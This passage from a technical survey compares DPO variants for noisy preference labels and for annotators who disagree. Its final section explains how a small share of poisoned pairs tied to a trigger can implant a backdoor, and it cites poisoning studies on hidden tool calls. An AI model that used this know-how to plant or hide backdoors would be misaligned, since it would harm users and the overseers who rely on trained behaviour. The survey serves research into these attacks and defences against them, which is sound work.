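| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 10% |
| PLC-DPO, full strength | 0.03 | 0.06 | 6% |

Because PLC-DPO standardizes the margin, a negative z means only that the margin is below average. The margin can still be positive, which is consistent with the label. With the same running statistics, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −0.92, a flipped share of 73% and a net weight of −0.07. PLC-DPO would therefore train the model against this pair's label, even though the margin mildly supports it. The tied state has a similar problem, because z = 0 marks a pair with an average margin rather than a margin of zero.

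### Noise that depends on the content

FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), by Xu and colleagues, uses the same likelihood loss as RE-PO but predicts a flip rate for each pair from its content. The predictor is a logistic regression on six numbers: the average and the absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. If the predicted rate exceeds one half, the update reverses direction, which neither cDPO nor rDPO can do for a single pair.

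FA-DPO uses absolute differences in features such as length, which don't show which answer has the larger value. It can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes when the lengths differ a lot, but not that they favour the longer answer. The proof that its regression converges assumes that the language model has already learned the true preferences.

Zhu and colleagues weight individual tokens instead of whole pairs, because a rejected answer can contain correct steps and a chosen one can contain errors. Their method, PORT, compares the two answers position by position. It gives a position less weight if the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected token than to the chosen one, relative to all tokens in the batch. With the published settings, the multipliers range only from 1.1 to 2.0, so every token counts for more than under DPO, and the smallest multiplier is still over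 half the largest. Part of PORT's effect may therefore come from a larger effective β.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes DPO-PRO, a true worst-case method in which only the preference probability can vary. It starts from a soft score q, such as the share of annotators who chose answer A, and moves it against the model's current leaning by √(ρ · q(1 − q)). With ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.95, the target for a model that favours A falls to 0.88. With q = 0.6, the target falls to 0.45 if the model favours A and rises to 0.75 if it favours B, so training pushes the model back from both sides until it settles at a margin of zero. This suits close comparisons, but a single binary label has q = 0 or 1, so the adjustment is zero and DPO-PRO is the same as plain DPO.

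Zhu and colleagues also list wDPO among the robust methods that work on whole answers, but they report no scores for it in their main results tables.

### When the label is right and the model is wrong

The weights in the table would be the same if the tenth label were correct, and the weighting would then reduce the most needed correction. As with the likelihood loss, a model that becomes confidently wrong early in training may stay wrong. At m = −5, Dr. DPO's weight is below 0.01 if the average probability in the batch is still 0.80.

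Annotators with unusual tastes are at risk for the same reason. Suppose the model has learned the majority's taste, and one annotator agrees with it on half of their pairs and disagrees on the rest, always by a margin of 2. RE-PO's estimate of that annotator's reliability settles at 0.5, where w equals σ(m), so all their labels get zero weight, including those that match the majority. If they disagree on more than half, RE-PO trains against their labels. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, Cao and colleagues found a large group with high estimated reliability and a tail with much lower estimates. They call the tail noisy annotators, but they measured only inconsistency with the model. Zhang and colleagues found sensible explanations for most of the disagreement they examined in this dataset.

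Errors that annotators share are worse still. In the earlier example of the broken link, once the model has learned the majority's mistake, the correct 40% of labels look like errors, and the bounded losses push the model towards always preferring the link.

Cho and colleagues' own diagnostics show how this can happen. They measured how well the flipped share q₂ separated artificially flipped pairs from untouched ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a run with 20% of labels flipped, the score was 0.73, and q₂ averaged 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. In a test they call hard-pair corruption, the results were much worse:

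| Labels flipped | Average q₂, flipped pairs | Average q₂, untouched pairs | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

With up to 20% of labels corrupted, PLC-DPO's ranking separated flipped pairs from untouched ones no better than chance, and at 5% it rated the flipped pairs as far more reliable. A likely reason is that when the model misjudges a pair, flipping the label makes it match the model's prediction. PLC-DPO also gave "flipped" the highest probability for 26% of all pairs when only 5% had been flipped. Cho and colleagues emphasize that q₂ rises with the amount of corruption and warn against reading it as an audit of the labels. Yeh and Li's failed attempt to flip labels using reward models trained on the same data supports that warning.

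### Warm-up periods and confidence gates

Every margin starts at zero, so margins carry no information about the labels until the model has learned something. Zhu and colleagues give a condition under which downweighting risky pairs is guaranteed to bring the gradient closer to the clean-label gradient. If labels are flipped uniformly at rate ε, then ε must exceed the average of σ(−m), where m is the margin. That average is 0.5 at the start of training, so the condition fails for every flip rate below one half, and downweighting removes more correct signal than noise. The condition begins to hold when a typical margin reaches about 1.4 for a flip rate of 20%, or 2.2 for 10%.

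PLC-DPO and FA-DPO both begin with a warm-up period. PLC-DPO runs plain DPO for the first 7% of training and then gradually strengthens the correction, so the first fifth of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction. FA-DPO fits its flip predictor during the language model's early training, then alternates between training the two. RE-PO has no separate warm-up, but its w stays close to η while margins are small, so it behaves like cDPO at that stage. Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO could assign high confidence to wrong labels if the starting model is badly misaligned, though they did not see this with the instruction-tuned models they started from.

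PLC-DPO's other safeguard is the confidence gate, which sets g low when no state clearly dominates. Removing both the warm-up and the gate lowered the average win rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B against DPO from 59.0% to 48.9%, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, removing only the warm-up gave 57.9%, close to the default's 58.3%, so the gate may matter more than the warm-up. But the gate measures only how decisive the scores are, so the tenth pair passes it at full strength whether its label is right or wrong.

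Cho and colleagues also tested how well q₂ predicts where a separate reward model disagrees with the label. On 8,000 held-out pairs without added noise, its separation score was 0.78. This shows that the margin reflects more than the model's own errors. However, most of the paper's win rates also rely on the same reward model, and reward models often disagree with labels on pairs where people's preferences differ.

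### Results with flipped labels

Each method does well in the paper that introduced it. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and measured the win rate against the dataset's chosen answers. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO scored 61.7%, rDPO 53.5% and DPO 49.0%. But Dr. DPO scored 56.7% without added flips. Corrupting 40% of the labels should not improve a model, so the win rates must contain considerable noise. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell with the added flips, as expected, from 66.2% to 58.8%.

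Liang and colleagues report the largest gains. On Reddit summaries with 40% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B won 75.8% of comparisons with ROPO and 49.6% with DPO. They call filtering the most effective part of the method, but their ablation on UltraFeedback suggests otherwise:

| Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
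| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, filtering and new answers | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

At both flip rates, changing the loss brought more than twice the improvement that filtering added.

Other teams' results are less favorable to Dr. DPO. Zhu and colleagues retrained several methods on AlpacaFarm data with 30% of labels flipped. On LLaMA2-7B, Dr. DPO won 61.6% of comparisons, about the same as rDPO (62.1%) and cDPO (60.5%), and more than DPO (56.8%). PORT, their own method, won 67.6%. On Anthropic's harmlessness data at a 40% noise level, Dr. DPO's lead over DPO was 8.4 points with uniform flips but 5.0 points when flips were concentrated on close comparisons, which is a more realistic form of noise.

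Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO and Dr. DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. With 30% noise, GPT-4o-mini preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 38.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% for DPO and at most 35.2% for DPO-PRO. With 60% noise, where most of the preference signal is reversed, DPO-PRO scored highest, at up to 29.0%, and Dr. DPO scored lowest, at 25.5%.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with other methods on two datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, which they describe as comparatively clean. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average win rate on three test sets against DPO trained on the same data, so 50% means no gain over DPO.

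| Method | Nectar, no flips | ORPO-mix, no flips | Nectar, 20% | ORPO-mix, 20% | Nectar, 30% | ORPO-mix, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 50.0% | 50.9% | 56.5% | 60.5% | 72.3% | 69.5% |
| ROPO | 25.9% | 50.3% | 56.5% | 62.0% | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 46.2% | 50.8% | 51.8% | 50.6% | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| RE-PO | 46.0% | 49.2% | 49.4% | 49.4% | 55.1% | 49.8% |

PLC-DPO and ROPO gain far more than the other methods once labels are flipped. Scores are measured against DPO, so they rise with noise as DPO gets worse. On clean Nectar data, ROPO lost almost three in four comparisons, perhaps partly because its fixed filter drops a fifth of the pairs however few are wrong.

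Cho and colleagues ran every rival method themselves, with one epoch of training and β = 0.01. At that β, a margin of 2 requires a change of 200 in log-odds, so margins may have stayed small. With small margins, Dr. DPO gives all pairs nearly equal weights and RE-PO's w stays near η, so neither method can single out suspicious pairs. A small β affects PLC-DPO and ROPO less, because PLC-DPO rescales the margins and ROPO's filter only ranks them. This difference could explain much of the gap in the table.

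In a separate test, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs of equally scored answers in random order. PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO rose from 58.3% with no such ties to 68.5% with 30%, while RE-PO reached only 51.6%. Judging by the diagnostics, the tied state contributed little to this rise. Its average share was 0.094 on the inserted ties and 0.084 on other pairs, and the flipped share separated the two groups slightly better. On MultiPref, the tied share rose only from 0.081 when annotators were unanimous to 0.100 when most of them called a tie. Removing the tied state lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

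### Results without added noise

The broadest comparison without artificial flips, also by Cho and colleagues, covers 57 combinations of training dataset, base model and test set. PLC-DPO had the highest average win rate against plain DPO, at 60.5%, followed by the method the paper calls rDPO, at 55.5%.

It is unclear which method Cho and colleagues ran as rDPO. Their list of baselines cites Park and colleagues, whose method corrects DPO's bias towards long answers, but their review of earlier work cites Ray Chowdhury and colleagues for the noise correction. These scores are therefore not evidence for or against robust DPO, and the table omits them.

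| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% |

PLC-DPO's higher average comes from two of the four datasets. On Nectar and ORPO-mix it did no better than DPO, as one would expect if most of their labels are right. On UltraFeedback, ROPO came within about a point of PLC-DPO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated the two methods about equal when it judged 200 AlpacaEval 2 answers from each, with 56.8% for PLC-DPO and 56.5% for ROPO.

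Many of the other methods did worse than plain DPO. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on UltraFeedback, its win rate against plain DPO was below 50% on six of seven test sets with cDPO, six with RE-PO and five with Dr. DPO. Some of these deficits are within the variation between training runs. When Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three random seeds and compared the results with one fixed DPO run, the average win rate was 47.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 41.3% on Vicuna, which has only 80 prompts.

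RE-PO's result contrasts with those in its own paper. Cao and colleagues report that, after training on UltraFeedback prompts, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. The Mistral result depends on the starting reliability and the speed at which η changes. The main experiments used the best combination of these settings, and the seven other combinations tested scored between 30.1% and 33.4%, still above DPO. On MultiPref, with a separate η for each annotator, the gains were 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama.

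DPO-PRO can perform worse than DPO when labels are reliable. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods using a Llama 3 model that wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% noise, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%.

A gain on data without added label flips is weak evidence that the original labels were noisy, though both Liang and colleagues and *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* interpret it that way. In the ROPO ablation on unaltered UltraFeedback, the new loss and the filter together scored 1.2 points below DPO, and the method beat DPO only after newly written answers were added. PLC-DPO's largest gain was on HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogues in which better-written answers replace the chosen ones. Few of its labels should be wrong, so correcting wrong labels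 is unlikely to explain PLC-DPO's 74% win rate there. On the original dialogues, where labelling errors are more common, its win rate was 56.5%.

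## What DPO learns when annotators want different things

The corrections described so far are meant to recover one true preference from imperfect labels. Many pairs have no single true preference because people want different things, as with the short and long necklace answers. DPO still fits a single reward function to everyone's labels.

### How β turns a majority into near-certainty

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers the short answer, the rest prefer the long one, and the data contain all their labels. By the formula from Chen and colleagues, DPO's ideal model multiplies the odds of the short answer over the long one by

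(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

For a 60–40 split at β = 0.1, this is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The table shows the result for a reference model that writes short and long answers equally often, assuming the same split holds for all such answers.

| Annotators who prefer short answers | Short answers after DPO, β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 52% | 51% |
| 55% | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| 60% | 98% | 69% | 60% |
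| 70% | 99.98% | 84% | 70% |

The trained model reproduces the split only at β = 1. A small β makes sense if a higher reward means a better answer for everyone, but here it only means that more people prefer the answer. IPO amplifies the split much less than DPO. With a 60–40 split, its average target margin is 0.1, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a short answer by 2.7, so the model gives short answers 73% of the time.

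Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, measured an overshoot of this sort. They grouped 348 annotators of English tweets into three clusters by their labelling patterns and trained one copy of GPT-4.1 mini to imitate each cluster. The cluster least inclined to call tweets sexist had a target of 21.5% "yes" answers. Its model gave 21.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.5% after DPO at β = 0.1. The cluster most inclined to say yes had a target of 63.5%, and its model rose from 64.6% to 95.3% after DPO.

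β was probably not the only cause. The DPO pairs came only from tweets on which the clusters disagreed, and on those the first cluster would usually be the one saying no. When the researchers added pairs from tweets on which all clusters agreed, the overshoot disappeared.

### Votes without strength of feeling

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The low-income minority relies on that information to work out how to afford college. Training on both groups' labels teaches the assistant to mention the grant less.

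In an invented example, answer A leaves the grant out and answer B explains it. For 60% of users, A is better by 2 points of reward, and for the other 40% it is worse by 10. On average, A is worse by 2.8 points. But if each annotator picks the answer that is better for them, A gets 60% of the labels, and DPO at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A over B by 58. The labels would be the same if A were worse for the minority by 100 points or by 0.1.

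Under the Bradley–Terry model, strength of feeling affects the labels a little, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. The majority then picks A 88% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A gets 53% of the labels and DPO multiplies A's odds by about 3. If the majority gained only 1 point from A, its share would drop to 44% and DPO would favour B. But the logistic curve soon flattens, and someone who loses 3 points from A already rejects it 95% of the time, so a far greater loss can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same bias, in which standard preference learning gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

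A different loss function can't recover the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always rank answers by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof covers annotators who always choose what they prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Bradley–Terry annotators and other continuous models of choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that it isn't clear whether RLHF and DPO satisfy users on average.

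The average is not obviously the right goal either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the model's input, such as the annotator's income or the instruction the annotator received. For example, Anthropic's HH-RLHF data mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, and the input to a model trained on the mixture doesn't include which criterion the annotator was asked to use.

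Their main theorem is that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals each voter ranks below it. Here, an answer's Borda count is its probability of winning a comparison, averaged over the alternatives in the data. Shirali and colleagues prove the same for DPO. With enough data, the answers with the highest Borda count rise most in probability relative to the reference model.

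At the minimum of the loss, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal the observed one, because otherwise a small change in that answer's reward would improve the fit. An answer with a higher fitted reward also has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by fitted reward gives the same order as ranking them by observed average win rate.

The grant example shows how this differs from a majority vote if we add a third answer, C, which explains the grant badly. Everyone prefers B to C, but low-income students still prefer C to A. Annotators always choose the answer they prefer, and each pair comes up equally often.

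| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, omits the grant | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, explains it well | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C, explains it badly | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Adding C to the data puts B first, although 60% of people still prefer A to B and nobody's opinion of either has changed. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these win rates gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's, so at β = 0.1 DPO multiplies the odds of B over A by about 21. Without C in the data, it multiplied the odds of A over B by 58.

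The majority could also restore A to first place by lying. If high-income annotators claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known of this incentive to misreport under the Borda rule.

Borda counts can also favour an answer that few people feel strongly about. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. They lead short summaries by only 50.2% to 49.9%, so at β = 0.1 DPO would multiply the odds of a medium summary over a short one by only 1.1. DPO loses more by failing to favour short summaries, since a policy trained on average reward would multiply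 the odds of a short summary over a medium one by 28.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often the choice of alternatives matters by estimating rewards from 1,519 Pew survey questions and varying how often each option appeared in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. The options were survey answers rather than text from a language model. Most preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, where the Borda count reduces to the majority vote.

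### Soft labels from vote counts

Some datasets record how many people favoured each answer. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, turn the counts v₁ and v₂ into an estimated preference probability:

q = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%. With c = 1, a vote of 101 to 9 gives 91%, 15 to 14 gives 52%, and 14 to 9 gives 60%. The DPO version of the method, VDPO, minimizes q · L(m) + (1 − q) · L(−m). This is cDPO with a separate smoothing constant, 1 − q, for every pair.

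Soft labels prevent DPO from treating a 14–9 vote as unanimous, but they don't remove the amplification through β. For that vote, VDPO's ideal model at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 58. The IPO version, VIPO, sets the target margin to q − 1/2, so it multiplies the odds by 2.7.

Cho, Park and Lee tested both on Reddit comments, using each comment's votes. The table gives LLaMA-7B's win rate against the model before preference training.

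| Method | Reddit posts | AlpacaFarm prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 36.5% | 28.1% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.3 | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| IPO | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| VDPO | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| VIPO | 49.6% | 51.7% |

cDPO ignores the votes but achieves most of VDPO's gain over DPO, so much of that gain may come simply from keeping margins finite. With Pythia-2.8B, DPO scored 52.9% on Reddit posts and VDPO 53.4%, well within the reported error of about two points. An AI judge picked the winners, and a win rate of this kind doesn't show whether people in the minority got answers they liked.

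### Matching the spread of opinion in a group

A developer might want the model to express each view about as often as people hold it. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, propose group distributional preference optimization (GDPO) for this purpose. The model first states a belief b, such as "somewhat good job" in reply to a question about the European Union's climate policy, and then writes an answer that expresses it. The loss has two parts:

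GDPO loss = calibration loss + L(m_b)

The calibration loss pulls the model's probability for each belief towards that belief's share in the group. The second part is the ordinary DPO loss, but with a margin m_b that depends on both the prompt and the belief.

In an experiment comparing DPO with GDPO, researchers used GPT-3.5 to turn survey questions from the GlobalOpinionQA dataset into short dialogues. The chosen answers followed the distribution of opinion in one country, and the rejected answers expressed other views at random. During DPO training, the margin between chosen and rejected answers rose on pairs that favoured the most common belief, but it was negative and kept falling on pairs that favoured the least common one. Under GDPO, the margin rose for both kinds of pairs.

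This contrast arises partly because, when two people label the same pair in opposite ways, the margin for one label is the negative of the margin for the other, so DPO can't raise both. GDPO can raise both margins because the stated belief gives the two labels different inputs.

The next table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of beliefs and the real one, where zero means they are identical.

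| Country and model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| United States, Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan, Pythia-2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa, Pythia-2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

Every model was further from the country's opinions after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, as the amplification formula would suggest. GDPO's improvement comes from its calibration loss, since training on the second part of its objective alone did little to correct the distribution.

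GDPO requires data on which belief each answer expresses and how common that belief is. Most preference datasets include neither, though Yao and colleagues suggest inferring beliefs from the text. The method also needs a separate model for each group. Matching the distribution suits a simulated opinion poll better than an assistant, because if 8% of the group holds a user's view, that user would get an answer expressing it only about 8% of the time.

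### Training for the worst-off group

If the dataset records which group each annotator belongs to, training can focus on the group that the model serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize

max over groups g of (average DPO loss on the labels of group g)

The algorithm gives each group a weight. When the model's loss on a group's pair is high, it multiplies that group's weight by a larger factor, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. Groups with high accumulated losses therefore have more influence on later updates. The weighting also corrects for group size, so having fewer pairs doesn't put a group at a disadvantage.

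The method adds the group's identity to the prompt so that the model can answer each group differently. Without the group's identity, two groups with exactly opposite preferences would have losses L(m) and L(−m). The larger of these losses is smallest at m = 0, so training would leave the model at the reference, however large the majority was.

Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on opinions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the IPO version of their method. Compared with ordinary IPO, their method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the country where the model did worst, and it narrowed the gap between countries. They acknowledge that focusing on the worst-performing group can lower average performance, and that the method helps little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

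"Worst-off" here means the group whose labels the model predicts worst, which may not be the group its answers harm most. In the grant example, the loss still doesn't reflect that one group loses 10 points and the other gains 2.

### A mixture of models for unknown types

Datasets often don't record annotators' groups, or the relevant groups don't match any demographic category. Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant link between their clusters and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) instead infers annotator types from the preference labels. Its method, EM-DPO, trains K models at once and alternates between two steps.

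First, it estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type k:

probability of type k ∝ (share of type k) × (product of σ(m_k) over the annotator's labels)

Here m_k is the margin under model k. The method then trains each model with DPO, weighting every annotator's pairs by these probabilities, and updates the shares. Suppose two types are equally common, and the first model gives each of an annotator's labels a probability of 70% while the second gives 40%. After one label, the annotator is 64% likely to be of the first type, and after five, 94% likely. The method therefore benefits from data that shows which labels came from the same person, but it needs no other information about that person.

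If each person makes only one two-way comparison, the annotator types can be impossible to recover. Suppose half the population likes long answers and the other half dislikes them just as strongly. Every comparison then splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about length, so more annotators won't help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related ambiguity, in which split votes may come from lasting differences between people or from people who had to pick a winner when they would have called a tie.

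Asking people to choose among three answers can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. If half the population gives short, medium and long answers rewards of −2, 0 and 2, and the other half reverses those rewards, 44% of people choose short, 12% medium and 44% long. An indifferent population would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that three-way choices identify the whole distribution of tastes, even with one choice per person. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the answers vary enough in those features, and that people's tastes don't affect which answers they see. Many two-way comparisons per person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

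They tested this with simulated users who each made one choice. Each user had one of three personality types, the first two of which were exact opposites. The scores are accuracies for the best model in each set.

| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
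| Separate DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved results for the two opposed annotator types and slightly worsened them for the third, but the results remain far below those with known types. The comparison favors the known-type benchmark, which also had more data.

When the developer can't tell which type a user is, one model has to serve every type. Chidambaram and colleagues train that model to minimize the largest regret across types, where regret is the reward a type loses by not having its own best model. On survey opinions from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for plain DPO. On the personality data, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14.

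Shirali and colleagues found a direct loss that does learn the average reward, but it needs a label from every type on every pair and uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of everyone picking A rather than everyone picking B equal e raised to the sum of their reward gaps, so unanimous votes can be used to measure how strongly people prefer one answer. Using only unanimous votes can leave most of the data unused, since a panel of three high-income and two low-income students would agree on the grant question only about once in 590 comparisons. The researchers prove that with more than three types, any direct loss that learns the average reward must discard the pairs on which people disagree.

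In their test on relabelled HH-RLHF dialogues, where three types of annotator preferred different response lengths, this loss raised Llama-3-8B's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. When data are scarce, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores and using the averages to relabel the pairs before running DPO.

### How noise correction can erase a minority

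Noise correction and these remedies rest on opposite assumptions about the same labels. The table covers a case where a 60–40 split is entirely honest disagreement but a developer treats part of it as error. It shows the population preference implied by each loss and the resulting change in odds at β = 0.1.

| Loss | Implied preference | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 58–42 | 25 |
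| DPO | 60–40 | 58 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 62.5–37.5 | 165 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.3 | 75–25 | 59,000 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.4 | 100–0 | No limit |

A developer who assumes 40% noise, the top of the often-quoted 20–40% range, could therefore remove the preferences of a 40% minority entirely. rDPO is designed to subtract the votes expected from labeling mistakes, and at ε = 0.4 those account for every minority vote.

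Methods based on each pair's margin, such as RE-PO, carry the same risk. Deleting pairs with split votes has a milder effect because it removes both sides, so the developer at least doesn't train the model to favour the majority on those questions. The model's answers to them then depend on the reference model and on what it learned from other pairs.

Keeping every dissenting label is also unsafe, because some are mistakes. A separate model fitted to careless annotators would learn their mistakes as if they were preferences.

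### The case for one shared standard

Some disagreements shouldn't be settled by representing every view. If a fifth of a group holds a false belief about vaccines, a model calibrated to the group would assert it in a fifth of its answers, and a mixture of models could include one that always asserts it. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that truthfulness, safety and privacy should act as constraints where they apply, so that no gain in user satisfaction can offset a violation. Shirali and colleagues likewise accept that a single policy may be better than personalization when a broadly shared notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

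Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a way to keep helpfulness from outweighing safety. They trained reward models on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, then checked how often each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one. A standard reward model did so 25.1% of the time. Another model predicted a spread of possible rewards for each answer, and they scored answers by the bottom 1% of that spread, so that an answer had to look acceptable under both kinds of label. This method reduced the rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

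The argument for a shared standard doesn't justify using the majority's labels as that standard. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured broken links, and the links would still be broken if more people had chosen them. Factual claims should be checked against evidence, and safety rules should be set by someone with the authority to do so.

People disagree about where such rules should apply. Zhou and colleagues note that words like "safe" and "fair" have no fixed boundaries, and that annotators may disagree about them because of expertise, culture or legitimate differences in values. A developer who imposes one standard still has to choose the threshold for what counts as harmful, because the preference labels don't determine it.

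## How a small share of corrupted pairs implants a behaviour or a backdoor

If an attacker controls 1% of the preference pairs, DPO will learn the preferences in the other 99% on any question that those pairs address. Successful attacks therefore usually tie the unwanted behaviour to something that clean pairs rarely or never contain, such as a trigger in the prompt.

### Why a trigger needs so little data

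Suppose every pair sets a harmless answer against a harmful one, and a simplified model has only two numbers to learn. The number a is its margin in favour of the harmless answer on ordinary prompts, and b is the change in that margin when the prompt contains the trigger:

margin on an ordinary prompt = a

margin on a prompt with the trigger = a + b

An attacker who swaps labels on ordinary prompts competes with the clean pairs, because both affect the same margin a, the implicit reward of the harmless answer minus that of the harmful one. If all clean labels favour the harmless answer and the attacker swaps a share s of them, a settles at log((1 − s) / s). This is 5.3 when s is 0.5%, 1.1 when s is 25%, and zero when s is 50%. The attacker can therefore weaken the preference for harmless answers, but must swap more than half the labels to reverse it.

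With a trigger, the clean pairs no longer compete with the corrupted ones, because they don't contain the trigger and so have no effect on b. Every pair that contains the trigger favours the harmful answer, so b keeps falling, even after a + b becomes negative. The clean pairs keep the value of a high, so the model still behaves normally on ordinary prompts.

DPO's weighting also helps the attacker. Once the model scores harmless answers higher by a margin of 2, swapped pairs that make up 0.5% of the data receive about 3.6% of the total weight.

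The attacker doesn't always need a trigger in the prompt. Few clean pairs mention any particular soft drink, for example, so there is little to counteract a modest number of corrupted pairs that reward praise of one brand. Making a model harmful in general is much harder, because thousands of clean pairs reward harmless responses.

If clean pairs have no effect on b, the number of poisoned pairs should matter more than their share of the data. Experiments on other kinds of training support this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish, although the largest model saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The researchers found the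 same pattern in supervised fine-tuning but did not test preference pairs.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs designed to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The clean data was still important because it kept the behaviour conditional on the trigger, as *a* does in the simplified model.

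Percentages can therefore be misleading when datasets differ in size. In the experiments below, 0.5% of one dataset is 212 pairs, while 3% of another is about 5,000 pairs.

### Choosing which pairs to corrupt

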